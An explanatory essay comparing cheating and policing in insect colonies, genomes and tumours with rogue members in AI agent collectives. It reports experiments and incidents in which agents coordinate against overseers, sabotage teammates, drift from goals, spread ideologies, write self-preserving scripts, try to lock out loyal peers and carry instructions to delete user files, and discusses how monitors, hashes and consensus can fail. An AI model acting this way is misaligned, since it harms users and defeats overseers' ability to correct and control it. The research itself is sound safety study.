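Colonies also prevent conflicts. If honeybee larvae could choose, about half should become queens, but workers control their food, so only about 0.01% do. In *Melipona* stingless bees, queens and workers are the same size and grow in identical sealed cells, so workers can't control which larvae become queens. Up to 20% of larvae become queens, and workers kill almost all of these queens, so the colony loses the food and labour used to raise them.

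Even a colony of clones may need policing. *Dysfunctional reproductive physiology, and not reproductive activation, triggers policing in experimental colonies* (2013) describes a clonal ant species whose colonies alternate between laying eggs and gathering food. The ants kill nestmates that reproduce at the wrong time. Mutation can also produce parasites among clones. *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites* (Trible, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant strain of a clonal ant that developed queen-like features and depended on normal workers to survive.

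The Cape honeybee of South Africa shows how much damage a successful cheat can do. Its workers can produce daughters without mating, and they invade the colonies of a neighbouring subspecies. Their eggs escape policing, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. According to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, the descendants of a single worker have destroyed thousands of colonies a year since 1990. The invaders are nearly identical genetically, but their similarity to one another does not protect their hosts.

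### Selfish genes inside the genome

Conflict can also arise between the genes in a single cell. In animals with two parents, a gene normally has a 50% chance of passing to each offspring. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) describes stretches of DNA that improve their own chances at the expense of other genes, even when this harms the organism. Some do this by destroying sperm that don't carry them.

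Suppose a rare selfish gene passes to 90% of its carrier's offspring instead of the usual 50%. If the carrier would normally have 100 offspring, an ordinary gene would reach 50 of them. The selfish gene can reduce the number of offspring to 60 and still reach 54, so it will spread even though its carrier has 40% fewer offspring.

Most of the carrier's other genes reach fewer offspring as a result, so a mutation in any of them that disables the selfish gene will tend to spread. Using mathematical models, Scott and West (2019) found in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* that the more a selfish gene harms the organism, the more likely the rest of the genome is to suppress it. Selection also favors more harmful selfish genes, which makes suppression more likely. The rest of the genome generally suppresses selfish genes even when several act together.

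However, *Ancient gene drives* notes that some selfish genes have persisted at stable levels in wild populations, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years.

### Cooperation among cancer cells

Cancer cells that have escaped the body's controls can also cooperate with one another. Capp and colleagues describe a breast cancer in which one group of cells needed a growth signal made by another, so the tumour needed both to grow fully. In a mouse model of lung cancer, two types of cell could spread to other organs together, but neither could alone.

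Some of this cooperation may be accidental, since a cell that releases a substance for its own benefit may also help its neighbours. Cancer cells in the same tumour are also closely related, so selection can favour sacrifices among them under Hamilton's rule. They still have most of the genes that healthy cells use to cooperate, and can use them to build a tumour.

Tumours then face cheating among their own cells. Some cancer cells release a protein called VEGF, which makes blood vessels grow. Nearby cells get the extra oxygen without spending resources on making the protein, so they may multiply faster than the cells that make it. Capp and colleagues note that these free riders might drive a cooperative population of cancer cells to extinction. Tumours have had little time to evolve defences against them, because nearly all cancers die with their host.

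### Levin's alternative to the cheating account

The biologist Michael Levin thinks the more basic question is why cells ever do anything except behave like cancer. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* points out that all cells descend from single-celled organisms that multiplied whenever they could. Levin's answer is that cells in a body form a network that pursues larger goals than any of them could alone. Levin uses "goal" to mean a state that a system works to restore, as a thermostat restores a temperature. A salamander's cells, for example, can regrow a lost leg and stop when it is complete.

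Many cells are connected by gap junctions, small channels that let electrical and chemical signals pass directly from inside one cell to inside the next. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, which Levin co-wrote, gives the example of a cell whose calcium level rises because of an injury. The calcium spreads to its neighbours with nothing to mark where it came from, so all of them respond as if they had been injured. On this view, the cells are as selfish as before, but the self they serve now includes their neighbours.

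*Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (Moreddu and Levin, 2025) describes cancer as the result of cells disconnecting from this network. A disconnected cell no longer receives the signals that maintain the organ's shape, and its goals shrink to its own survival and growth. It then treats the rest of the body as its surroundings.

In the cheating account, a cell gains an advantage by breaking the rules, usually because of a mutation, and the body has to restrain or kill it. In Levin's account, a cell with undamaged genes could become cancerous just by losing contact with its neighbours, and reconnecting the cell might cure it.

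There is some evidence for both predictions. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* says that physical barriers between cells can cause cancer without any earlier genetic damage. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* reports that embryos and regenerating tissue can make cancer cells behave normally again. It also argues that flatworms called planarians, which have many dividing cells and regenerate very well, resist cancer. But Aktipis and colleagues list repeated reports of tumours in planarians, some of them malignant, which weakens that example.

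The two accounts can both be partly right. Some cancer-causing mutations close gap junctions, so a mutation may disconnect a cell. Selection then favours the cell's fastest-dividing descendants, which may acquire further mutations that stop them from responding to the body's signals even if the connection is restored.

Connection alone doesn't keep a cell healthy. Capp and colleagues describe brain tumours called astrocytomas, whose cells grow long, thin tubes and communicate through gap junctions. These connections help the tumour invade the brain and survive radiotherapy.

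## What forms could a rebellion inside an AI collective take?

Unlike cancer cells, AI agents can try to persuade their neighbours to join them, so a rebellion inside an AI collective could take forms that have no close parallel in a body.

A member rebelling against its collective is different from a collective turning on its overseers, which is what happened in the July attack. Anderson describes a milder case from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that instances of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

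A member's rebellion can be good for people, as it was when a few agents refused to join the July attack. A rebel can also win over most of the other members, in which case its goal becomes the collective's and a member that sticks to the original task becomes the rogue.

| Form | How it starts | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| **Quiet shirking** | A member gains little from its own effort or relies on its peers | Cooperative messages but little useful work |
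| **Goal drift** | Pressure or a misleading record builds up in an agent's context | Small departures from the task |
| **A spreading idea** | An agent persuades others, which persuade more | The same new goals and phrases in many agents' messages and notes |
| **A faction** | Members favour those with the same label or instructions | Agreement within groups and deadlock between them |
| **A captured coordinator** | Somebody misleads or impersonates the agent that assigns work | Obedient members doing the wrong work |
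| **A component with its own aim** | Training rewards a part for something that only resembles the collective's goal | Good work until circumstances change |

### Quiet shirking

*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) explains why a team member can gain by shirking. In a team of *n*, each member supplies all of its own effort but gets only 1/*n* of the benefit. Suppose that one member of a team of six could spend five hours on an improvement that would save the team 12 hours in total. The team would gain seven hours overall, but the member would lose three, because its share of the saving is only two hours.

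An AI agent with a limited budget could face the same choice, although the agents on the July message board mostly shared their work. Training might make shirking more common. Anderson warns that if developers reward agents for their apparent contribution to a group, the agents may learn to free-ride, claim undeserved credit and hide their methods so that others can't copy them.

Low output isn't good evidence of shirking, though. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares debates between language models with human groups, where output per person is known to fall as a group grows. It fell much faster among the models, mainly because their work was redundant. If the correlation between any two members' answers is *ρ*, then *n* members are worth about

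*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. The paper estimates *ρ* at 0.56 to 0.85 for the models and 0.02 to 0.35 for people. Ten models are therefore worth only 1.2 to 1.7 independent ones, while ten people are worth 2.4 to 8.5. An observer might conclude that most of the models were slacking when they were all working hard on the same thing.

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes "cognitive loafing", a behaviour closer to shirking, in which a model reasons less independently when it expects to have peers, even if it exchanges no messages with them. This could also be deference, if the model assumes its peers are probably right.

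A member that shirks or breaks its promises may still sound helpful. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, cook soup together in a version of the video game Overcooked. The players could chat during each three-minute game. In three quarters of the 720 games, one player had hidden instructions to undermine the team about 30% of the time. Depending on the game, that player broke its promises, took over other players' jobs, or left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables.

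Teammates eventually identified the saboteur in 88% to 97% of games, depending on the type of sabotage. Misplacing ingredients did the most damage. It also took teammates about 30 actions longer to notice than the other two types, because each move looked harmless and only the team's overall progress suffered.

Naming the culprit wasn't enough for the team to recover, but it helped when the same message also described the problem, such as that the tomatoes were already in the pot. Players sent such a message in 61% of games with a promise-breaker but only 31% of games with misplaced ingredients. Only the teams with a promise-breaker clearly recovered, often by taking over the culprit's work. Telling players to look harder for culprits cut output by 37.5% in games where there was no culprit.

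### Goal drift in a long-running agent

Goal drift is a gradual change in what an agent pursues, through its context, its memory or further training. Menon, Saebo and colleagues tested it in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) by having language models run a simulated investment fund. In the main test, the models were told to maximise profit, while news and stakeholder messages pressed them to reduce emissions instead. The drift score was roughly the share of the money they invested against their instructions.

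GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted under this pressure, while newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the full record of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted and had them take over from it. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reasoned at length before acting typically recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

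In another test, the agents had to switch partway through from reducing emissions to maximising profit. Most of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini spent new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. An observer who read only their statements about the goal or looked only at their latest purchases would have missed the problem.

These results matter for collectives because agents often hand work to each other, as they did on the July message board. If a collective replaces a drifting member with a new instance, the new instance may pick up the same drift from the old member's notes.

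An agent can also seem to rebel because it keeps pursuing its old goal after its instructions change. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the instructions after 15 rounds to give the opposite goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. The version of Sonnet that reasoned at length usually switched to the new goal.

*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in long conversations and that reminding the model of its goal reduced it. Menon and colleagues ran only ten simulations per condition and got different results in a simulated emergency room, so neither study gives a general rate of drift.

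### Ideas that spread between agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent could spread a new goal through a team by persuasion. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on.

Each team had six agents, and each agent ran for 30 turns. Five worked through a list of coding tasks on a shared machine. They could message each other and write notes in private memory files. The sixth agent had instructions to spread an ideology and could only send messages.

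Papadopoulos and colleagues tested four ideologies. Concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AIs were mostly benign, while the supremacy of AI over people and the dominance of one country were harmful. The last had separate versions for China, the United States and Germany. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, repeatedly rewrote the sixth agent's instructions, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. They used Kimi because Claude models refused to write mind viruses.

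At the end, the five coding agents learned that their context was about to be wiped and had one last turn to write down what mattered to them. Another language model scored each memory file from 0 to 3 for how strongly it supported the ideology, and only a 3 counted as an infection. This measure can miss agents that adopt an idea without recording it. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, didn't record the AI welfare ideology, apparently because it wasn't capable enough to use its memory file properly.

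The benign ideologies spread more easily than the harmful ones. AI supremacy spread through teams running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The layout of the network also affected how far the ideas spread. The sixth agent could message everyone in one layout, but in the other it could message only one agent, which could then message the rest. The ideas rarely got past that agent.

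In one whale welfare trial, Claude Haiku agents set aside their coding tasks to plan software for translating whale sounds. In an AI supremacy trial, Gemini agents wrote scripts to keep their new ideology on the machine and sent a command to the cloud service that hosted it. Agents sent such a command in only one of 20 trials, but they wrote self-preserving scripts much more often.

Agents infected with a harmful ideology often discussed converting or "purging" the others. Both the agent that introduced the ideology and agents it had converted started such conversations. One infected agent called a teammate a "Hostile Artifact" and asked for help locking it out of the code. Another reported that the network was "83% pure", which is five agents out of six. The infected agents were trying to police the group, but they treated those that had kept to their original task as the rogues.

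### When does an idea keep spreading?

Suppose that each convert reaches five new agents and 30% of them adopt its idea. Each convert then makes 1.5 more on average, so starting from one convert, the tenth round produces about 58 new ones. If only 2% adopt the idea, each convert makes just 0.1 more on average and the idea soon dies out. If each contact succeeds with probability *p*, a convert has to reach more than 1/*p* agents for the idea to keep growing, so it needs to reach at least four agents at 30% but more than 50 at 2%.

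These are averages. Even at 30%, the idea dies out about a third of the time, because the first few converts may happen to persuade nobody. Growth also slows once most agents have heard the idea, which happens quickly in a team of six.

To study how ideologies spread through larger networks, Papadopoulos and colleagues ran chains of meetings. In each meeting, an infected agent talked to a new one. The new agent then lost its context and had only its files when it met the next agent. Some ideologies survived ten meetings almost intact, while others became milder but kept spreading. For instance, a message about American dominance became one about the agents' dependence on ordinary Linux computers. Instructions to copy the text word for word helped prevent such changes.

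Some mind viruses in these chains carried instructions to do something specific, such as deleting a user's files or running an unknown installation script. These spread best when they got into a file that the software added to the agent's instructions at each startup. Agents with the virus in that file infected their next contact 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents with it in another file. At 55%, the number of infected agents would keep growing if each one contacted two others on average.

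GPT-5.4 had resisted AI supremacy but was about as susceptible to these viruses as Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wouldn't spread them even when it was the first carrier, and instead deleted the instructions and warned the other agent.

Papadopoulos and colleagues consider mind viruses a real but currently limited threat. The viruses took a lot of work to make, and a short warning stopped nearly all of them. The same methods failed to produce a successful virus in a simulated social network, and the researchers found no highly successful one on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents. But the tests were short, and the results may not apply to ideas that nobody designed.

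The July incident is better evidence about ideas that nobody designed, since agents there continued an attack partly because their peers were doing it. Anderson points out that the agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat when they found the message board, so the group may have given them an excuse more than a new goal.

Anderson also suggests that ambitious goals may spread more than modest ones, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit help. A collective could become more ambitious over time as a result. The July agents aren't evidence for this, since they kept pursuing the modest goal of passing their tests.

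### Influence that neither side notices

An agent can also influence another without arguing for anything. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used the fact that a language model may associate a number with an unrelated idea. A preference for the number 613 made Qwen2.5-7B, the model they tested, more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

Weckbecker and colleagues told the first of six agents to love a particular number and spread that love. The first agent talked to the second, which talked to the third, and so on. The researchers then asked each agent for its favourite animal. They excluded the few conversations that mentioned the animal they were testing.

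For lions, the first agent gave the expected answer about 20 times as often after conversations about the linked numbers as after conversations about random numbers. By the sixth agent, the ratio had fallen to about two, and the effect was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

The researchers also looked for numbers that made the model more or less truthful. In a chain of three agents, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions differed between the two sets of numbers by an average of 1 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. The effect was real but very small, and the model was small and old.

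An observer would have noticed the agents' odd enthusiasm for a number, but not the number's connection to lions or truthfulness. A filter that looks for harmful ideas in messages could miss this kind of influence. The associations vary between models, so a hidden influence should pass more easily between agents that run on the same model.

### Factions

A group can split even if every member wants the same result. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 9 to 25 agents that ran on models from up to five families. In one game, the agents had to agree on a leader, and in another, on which members to remove. The agents succeeded or failed as a group, and none gained anything by favouring its own model family.

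In each round, every agent voted and told two others how it had voted. The researchers looked for clusters of agents that followed each other's votes and measured how well these clusters matched the model families. A score of 0 means no match beyond chance, and 1 means a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 when agents didn't know which family the others belonged to, and from 0.24 to 0.76 when they did.

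The factions followed the labels even when the labels were false, and arbitrary colours had a similar effect. Agents therefore sided with different models that shared their label over copies of their own model that didn't. This is further evidence that identical weights don't by themselves make agents loyal to each other.

In cooperative tasks, visible labels reduced the groups' success rate from 96% to 81% and increased the amount of text they generated before reaching a decision by 55% on average. None of the factions tried to sabotage the others or leave the group, so the experiment is better evidence of where a group might split than of rebellion.

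*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) found that agents without special instructions didn't polarise. When an agent with strong opinions faced a hostile neighbour, it either moved towards the neighbour's view or kept its own. Two communities that started with opposite opinions grew closer, unless the experimenters biased the agents towards evidence that confirmed their views. Disagreement alone may therefore not be enough to split a group, but labels or conflicting instructions can split one. The three Claude agents that fought over a backend had conflicting instructions.

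### Capture of the coordinator

A rebel that controls the agent assigning the work doesn't need to persuade the whole collective. For example, anyone who had taken over the main coordinator on the July message board could have redirected many agents.

The members would still be following orders, so an observer who checked only for disobedience would see nothing wrong. The coordinator might not be disloyal either. An outsider could mislead it, alter its notes or post under its name. Agents on the July board could post under another agent's name until they began to sign their messages.

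OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to each other. That deference would make a captured coordinator more dangerous.

There is little direct evidence of how easily a rebel could capture a coordinator. In *Mind Viruses*, ideas rarely spread through the single agent that connected the source to the rest of the team, but that agent didn't assign work as a coordinator would. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that companies will give some agents special permissions and let outsiders reach them only through several other agents. A mind virus might then be the only way to reach the agents with special permissions. Weckbecker and colleagues expect networks with a central hub to be especially vulnerable to hidden influence, because the effect weakens with each step and every agent is close to the hub.

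### Components with aims of their own

In the cases so far, a member goes wrong because of something in its context. A member could also come out of training with a different aim. Demski and Garrabrant (2018) ask in *Subsystem Alignment* how to build one agent out of parts that don't work against each other. They mostly mean parts inside a single system, but the same problem arises when the parts are agents in a collective.

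Dividing up a task can create conflict between an agent and its subagents. Suppose an agent built to design houses creates a subagent to design the stairs. A subagent that cares only about stairs may spoil the rest of the house, but one that has to understand and care about the whole house may have to do the entire job itself. If the main agent judges the stairs by the subagent's own reports, the subagent also has a reason to make the reports look good even if the stairs are bad.

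Conflict can also arise without anyone designing it. Training searches through a huge number of possible systems for one that scores well, and the system it finds may itself be pursuing a goal. AI safety researchers call such a system a mesa-optimiser. Its goal has to produce high scores in training but may lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproduction, but people want many other things and invented contraception.

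If such a component understood that it was being tested, it might behave well until the tests ended. To show why testing can't rule this out, Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that must always print 1, because printing 0 even once would be a disaster. Some short programs print 1 for an extraordinarily long time and then print 0. No formula that a computer could calculate gives, for every program size, a test long enough to catch all such programs of that size.

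They also warn against designs that work only if the parts are about equally capable. A supervisor that relies on outsmarting its subagents will fail if one of them becomes much smarter than the supervisor.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in a comment that the argument seems to assume subagents have long-term goals. A subagent that only wants to finish a drawing of some stairs in the next hour has little reason to seize control of the house. Giving subagents short, narrow tasks might reduce the danger, but it wouldn't help if training had accidentally given one of them a longer-term goal.

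This argument is about what could happen. The July incident supports only part of it, because nearly all the agents shared whatever bad habits training had reinforced, and none had learned an aim of its own in training.

### When every member turns at once

A correlated failure, in which many agents go wrong together, can produce a rebellion even if no agent set out to rebel. Anderson calls this a sudden turn. The agents don't need to have been plotting, or to have a hidden goal that they pursue in every situation.

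A sudden turn could begin with an idea that spreads from agent to agent, or with something that all the agents encounter independently, such as a popular website or a company's shared code. In the second case, the agents wouldn't have to exchange messages, so monitoring their communications wouldn't give any warning.

Suppose a collective has 1,000 members and each has a 1% chance of going wrong on a given day. If the members fail independently, about ten go wrong and roughly 990 are left to deal with them. If they all react identically, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none go wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do, leaving no members to deal with the failure.

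If a whole collective suddenly turned on its overseers, its members wouldn't think anyone had rebelled. Comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal a problem, because they would all look normal by the group's new standard. An observer would have to compare them with something outside the group, such as their original instructions or a differently trained model.

Anderson thinks AI companies underestimate this danger. Many safety arguments rely on evidence that current models don't pursue the same hidden goal across different situations. That evidence makes a long-planned revolt seem less likely, but it is little help in judging whether the same trigger could make many instances misbehave at once.

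### Bargaining or rebellion?

A collective can have internal conflict without a rebellion. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit considers systems where it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. A company is a good example because both the company and its employees have their own strategies, while a random crowd is a poor one because its behaviour is easier to predict from the individuals in it. If the parts of a system are agents, some disagreement among them is normal.

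In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo applies this idea to a single mind. He treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and bargain over how the whole agent develops. The agent also has a drive to make its goals simpler and more consistent, and the other goals bargain with that drive to avoid being absorbed or discarded. Outside incentives affect the strength of each goal's position but don't decide the result.

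No outside court enforces these bargains, so a subagent that becomes more powerful could break its earlier promises. Ngo tentatively suggests that an agent that ignores its past self's commitments has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. An agent that wants its current plans to last therefore has a reason to keep its past commitments. He compares this with the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still has to balance their rights against the benefits of central power.

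Ngo calls these ideas speculative. It isn't clear that the goals inside an AI system have enough information about their situation to bargain. The account fits a collective of separate agents better, since agents can clearly make offers and break promises.

Members have more reason to keep a bargain if they all expect to gain from it. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study when all members can gain. They represent each agent by a set of probabilities, which are higher for outcomes it favours, and combine the members' probabilities into a compromise. The compromise can make every member strictly better off than it was alone only if there are at least three possible outcomes, and even then it doesn't always do so.

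How a group makes decisions also affects whether its members accept them. If two agents toss a coin for a cake, the loser has the same reason to ignore the result as the loser of Powell's lottery. If one agent cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece, each does best by following the rule, and neither has much reason to break it afterwards.

This suggests that a member is bargaining if it objects through a procedure the group accepts and then abides by the result. It is rebelling if it secretly ignores the decision or stops the others from responding. The July agent that vetoed an email to a stranger was bargaining in this sense, and so was the agent that obeyed the veto. American states that challenge a federal law in court are also bargaining, whereas the southern states that seceded in 1860 and 1861 were rebelling.

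The distinction works only if the procedure gives members a real chance to object, unlike the 40-second deadline on the July board. Giving every member a say in everything has drawbacks too. Ngo notes that organisations tend to decay as boundaries between their parts break down, and that involving many subagents in each decision could cause the same problem. He suggests giving subagents clearly separate responsibilities or reorganising them from time to time, though they may not trust a reorganisation imposed from above.

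A collective can also settle its disputes fairly and still harm people outside it. Ngo suggests that a subagent sharing human values might gain influence over the other subagents because it could warn humans about them, even if it never did. That would give people some protection, but only if the subagent could reach them and they were willing to listen.

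## Would linked AIs suppress rogue members as an immune system does?

A collective that settles most disagreements through an accepted procedure still needs a way to deal with members that ignore the procedure. If the collective works like a body, the healthy majority would find and remove them. An AI collective would have some better tools for this than a body, but its members can also go wrong in ways that cells can't.

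### Comparing and replacing copies

A killer T cell has to judge another cell by the protein fragments on its surface, but an AI collective could compare all of a member's weights with a reference copy. It could do this by computing a short code, called a hash, from each set of weights. If even one weight differs, the hashes will almost certainly differ too.

A collective could also catch copying errors by hashing every new instance and discarding any whose hash didn't match the master copy's. A body has no master copy to check its new cells against. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, cite a mutation rate for cells like ours of at most one in ten billion DNA letters copied. A human cell has about six billion letters, so at that rate each division would introduce at most 0.6 new mutations on average.

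Removing a rogue agent is easier too. A mutation can disable the machinery a cell uses to destroy itself, but deleting an agent doesn't depend on anything inside the agent. Whoever controls the agent's computer can delete the agent and load a fresh copy, unless the rogue has copied itself elsewhere.

In the 2010 paper on software copies of human brains, Shulman described how a group might use these abilities to keep its members loyal. The group would save a copy of one mind, then put further copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing the software directly. Copies that passed might still change their values as their experiences diverged. To prevent this, members could agree to be deleted after a limited time and have fresh copies of the same saved mind take over their work, which would bring a benefit similar to the one human skin gets from shedding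 its cells.

Shulman thought some people would accept such terms. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might agree to deletion for a cause, as soldiers risk their lives for a country.

Replacing rogue members with copies of a saved mind depends on choosing the right mind to copy. If that mind had behaved well only because it knew about the tests, every replacement would have the same hidden fault. This is a serious weakness for AI collectives because nobody can yet determine a language model's loyalties from its weights.

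A hash also checks only the weights. The three Claude agents that fought over a backend would all have passed, because their conflicting goals came from their instructions. The collective can't require identical contexts, since members need different instructions to divide up the work. It can wipe a suspect's context, but then it loses what the agent had learned. If it lets the replacement read the old notes, the replacement may pick up the old goal, as models did in the simulated investment fund.

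Replacing members one at a time may fail against an idea that spreads. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once many agents have adopted a mind virus, the collective may have to reset most of them at once to keep it from coming back. If 50 of 100 agents carry an idea and each can win over one more agent per day, the idea will spread faster than a collective can remove it by resetting ten agents a day.

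### Ideas travel faster than mutations

A cell passes a mutation only to its own descendants. If a cancer cell and all its descendants divided once a day and none died, it would take 30 days to produce a billion cells. Real tumours usually take years, which gives the immune system time to respond. Linked AIs may have less time to respond to a rogue member, because an agent can post a message that a thousand others read within the hour.

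Boudry and Friederich call the spread of traits between members of the same generation "horizontal transmission." They expect it to be common among AIs, as it is in human culture, where companies copy their competitors' ideas.

The members that police a collective may also share the rogue's weaknesses. A body has many T cells with different receptors, so one may recognise a tumour that another misses, and although tumours can suppress T cells, they don't turn them into cancer cells. If all members of a collective run on the same model, an argument that converted one member may also convert the agent sent to investigate it.

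A collective could use differently trained models to police its members. These models would be less likely to fall for the same arguments as the agents they watched, but they might misunderstand those agents. Visible differences can also split a group, as they did when agents knew which model family the others belonged to.

### Would selection favour selfish members?

Bodies have immune systems because animals with better defences left more offspring over hundreds of millions of years. AI collectives have no such history, and selection might work against policing. For example, if a collective copied its most productive members, a member that cheated without getting caught might leave more copies than an honest one.

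In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a broader argument of this kind, which Boudry and Friederich describe and criticise. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, some leave more copies than others, and the copies inherit the traits responsible. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions as companies compete, and that selection will favour systems that preserve themselves and gather resources. Evolution produces altruism only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between partners who can return favours, and Hendrycks doubts that such circumstances will exist between people and much more capable AIs.

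Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development is closer to breeding dogs than to evolution in the wild. People choose which systems to copy, and they can choose docile and obedient ones even in a ruthless market. But they agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become very dangerous if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They are more worried than Boudry and Friederich. In a statement about their work, Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that human control over AI reproduction must be absolute and complete.

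Boudry answered them in July 2026 in *What Does AI Want?*. Boudry thinks current AIs have no drives of their own because people have bred them from the start, but supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. If feral AIs did appear, Boudry expects people would need domesticated ones to hunt them down, which is a version of the immune-system idea in which people choose the AIs that suppress the rogue ones.

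Breeders can also select for traits they don't want. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 20 agents arithmetic problems. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. In one market, an agent received 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

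At first, agents wrote about 309 tokens per problem, so they lost about 209 units on each. A typical agent, starting with 1,000 units, would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. After 25 rounds, the average agent wrote only 160 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. In another market, which charged nothing for tokens but fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%. When the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy ended at 67%, which wasn't a statistically significant change.

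The agents didn't know the payment rules and got no feedback, so none of them could have been scheming, and police looking for a cheat would have found nobody to remove. By the end, careless agents were the norm, so a careful one would have looked abnormal.

Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose two traits they knew were linked, since models calculate more accurately when they write out their working. The unwanted trait was carelessness rather than selfishness. The experiment therefore supports Hendrycks's general point that selection can change AIs in unintended ways, but not the prediction that they will become selfish.

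Theoretical models allow several outcomes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people will at first decide which AIs get computing power, and so which lineages grow. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models behaviour that benefits people as slowing an AI's immediate reproduction. Selection can still favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture may grow faster in the long run than either alone.

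### How many traitors can a group survive?

Computer scientists have studied a version of the rogue-member problem since the early 1980s. In the Byzantine generals problem, several generals surround a city and have to agree whether to attack or retreat. They can communicate only by messenger, and some are traitors who may tell different generals different things. A system has Byzantine fault tolerance if its loyal members can still reach agreement.

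Three generals can't be sure of agreeing on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose commander A tells B to attack, while C tells B that A's order was to retreat. Either A gave B and C different orders or C is lying. B receives the same messages in both cases, so B can't tell whether A or C is the traitor.

With a fourth general, D, the loyal generals can follow the majority. If A is loyal and orders an attack but D lies about the order, B hears "attack" from A and C and "retreat" from D, so B attacks, and C does the same. If A is the traitor and tells B and C to attack but D to retreat, the other three compare their orders, count two to attack and one to retreat, and all attack.

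Without signatures, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* traitors, so ten members can tolerate three and 1,000 can tolerate 333. If the generals sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, a traitor can't lie about what a loyal general said. Loyal generals can then agree on a commander's order no matter how many traitors there are, if messages arrive on time. However, the order may still be a bad one, and agreeing on it doesn't necessarily expose the traitors.

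This protection works well if members fail independently. Suppose each of ten members has a 5% chance of turning traitor, and the group can tolerate up to three traitors. The chance of four or more is about 0.1%. But if all ten react identically, the chance that they all turn at once is 5%, about 50 times as high. Adding members would make independent failures less dangerous but would leave this 5% unchanged.

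The theory also assumes that the number of traitors stays below a known limit. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that this assumption may not hold among language models, because a compromised agent can infect others. If a group of ten starts with one traitor and each traitor converts one more member per round, the group has four traitors after two rounds. The survey adds that language models can give different answers to the same question, so an odd answer is poor evidence that a member is a traitor.

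Groups of language models have sometimes tolerated more malicious members than the classical limit allows. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of seven working on school mathematics problems maintained consensus with up to six malicious members (85.7%), when the limit is two. This is probably because an honest agent can check a calculation itself instead of trusting the majority. It is much harder to check whether a teammate is disloyal. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) notes that agents can't tell trustworthy messages from treacherous ones from local information alone, and that a traitor can also lie about how confident it is.

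### The cost of false alarms

If rogues are rare, most of the members that even a good detector flags will be loyal. Suppose a collective of 10,000 agents has 10 rogues, and its detector catches 95% of rogues and wrongly flags 1% of loyal agents. It would flag about 100 loyal agents and about 10 rogues.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rogue** | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| **Loyal** | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

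The detector flags about 10 rogue agents and 100 loyal ones, so more than 90% of its alarms are false. If it ran every day and wrongly flagged loyal agents at random, it would flag half of all loyal agents at least once within 69 days.

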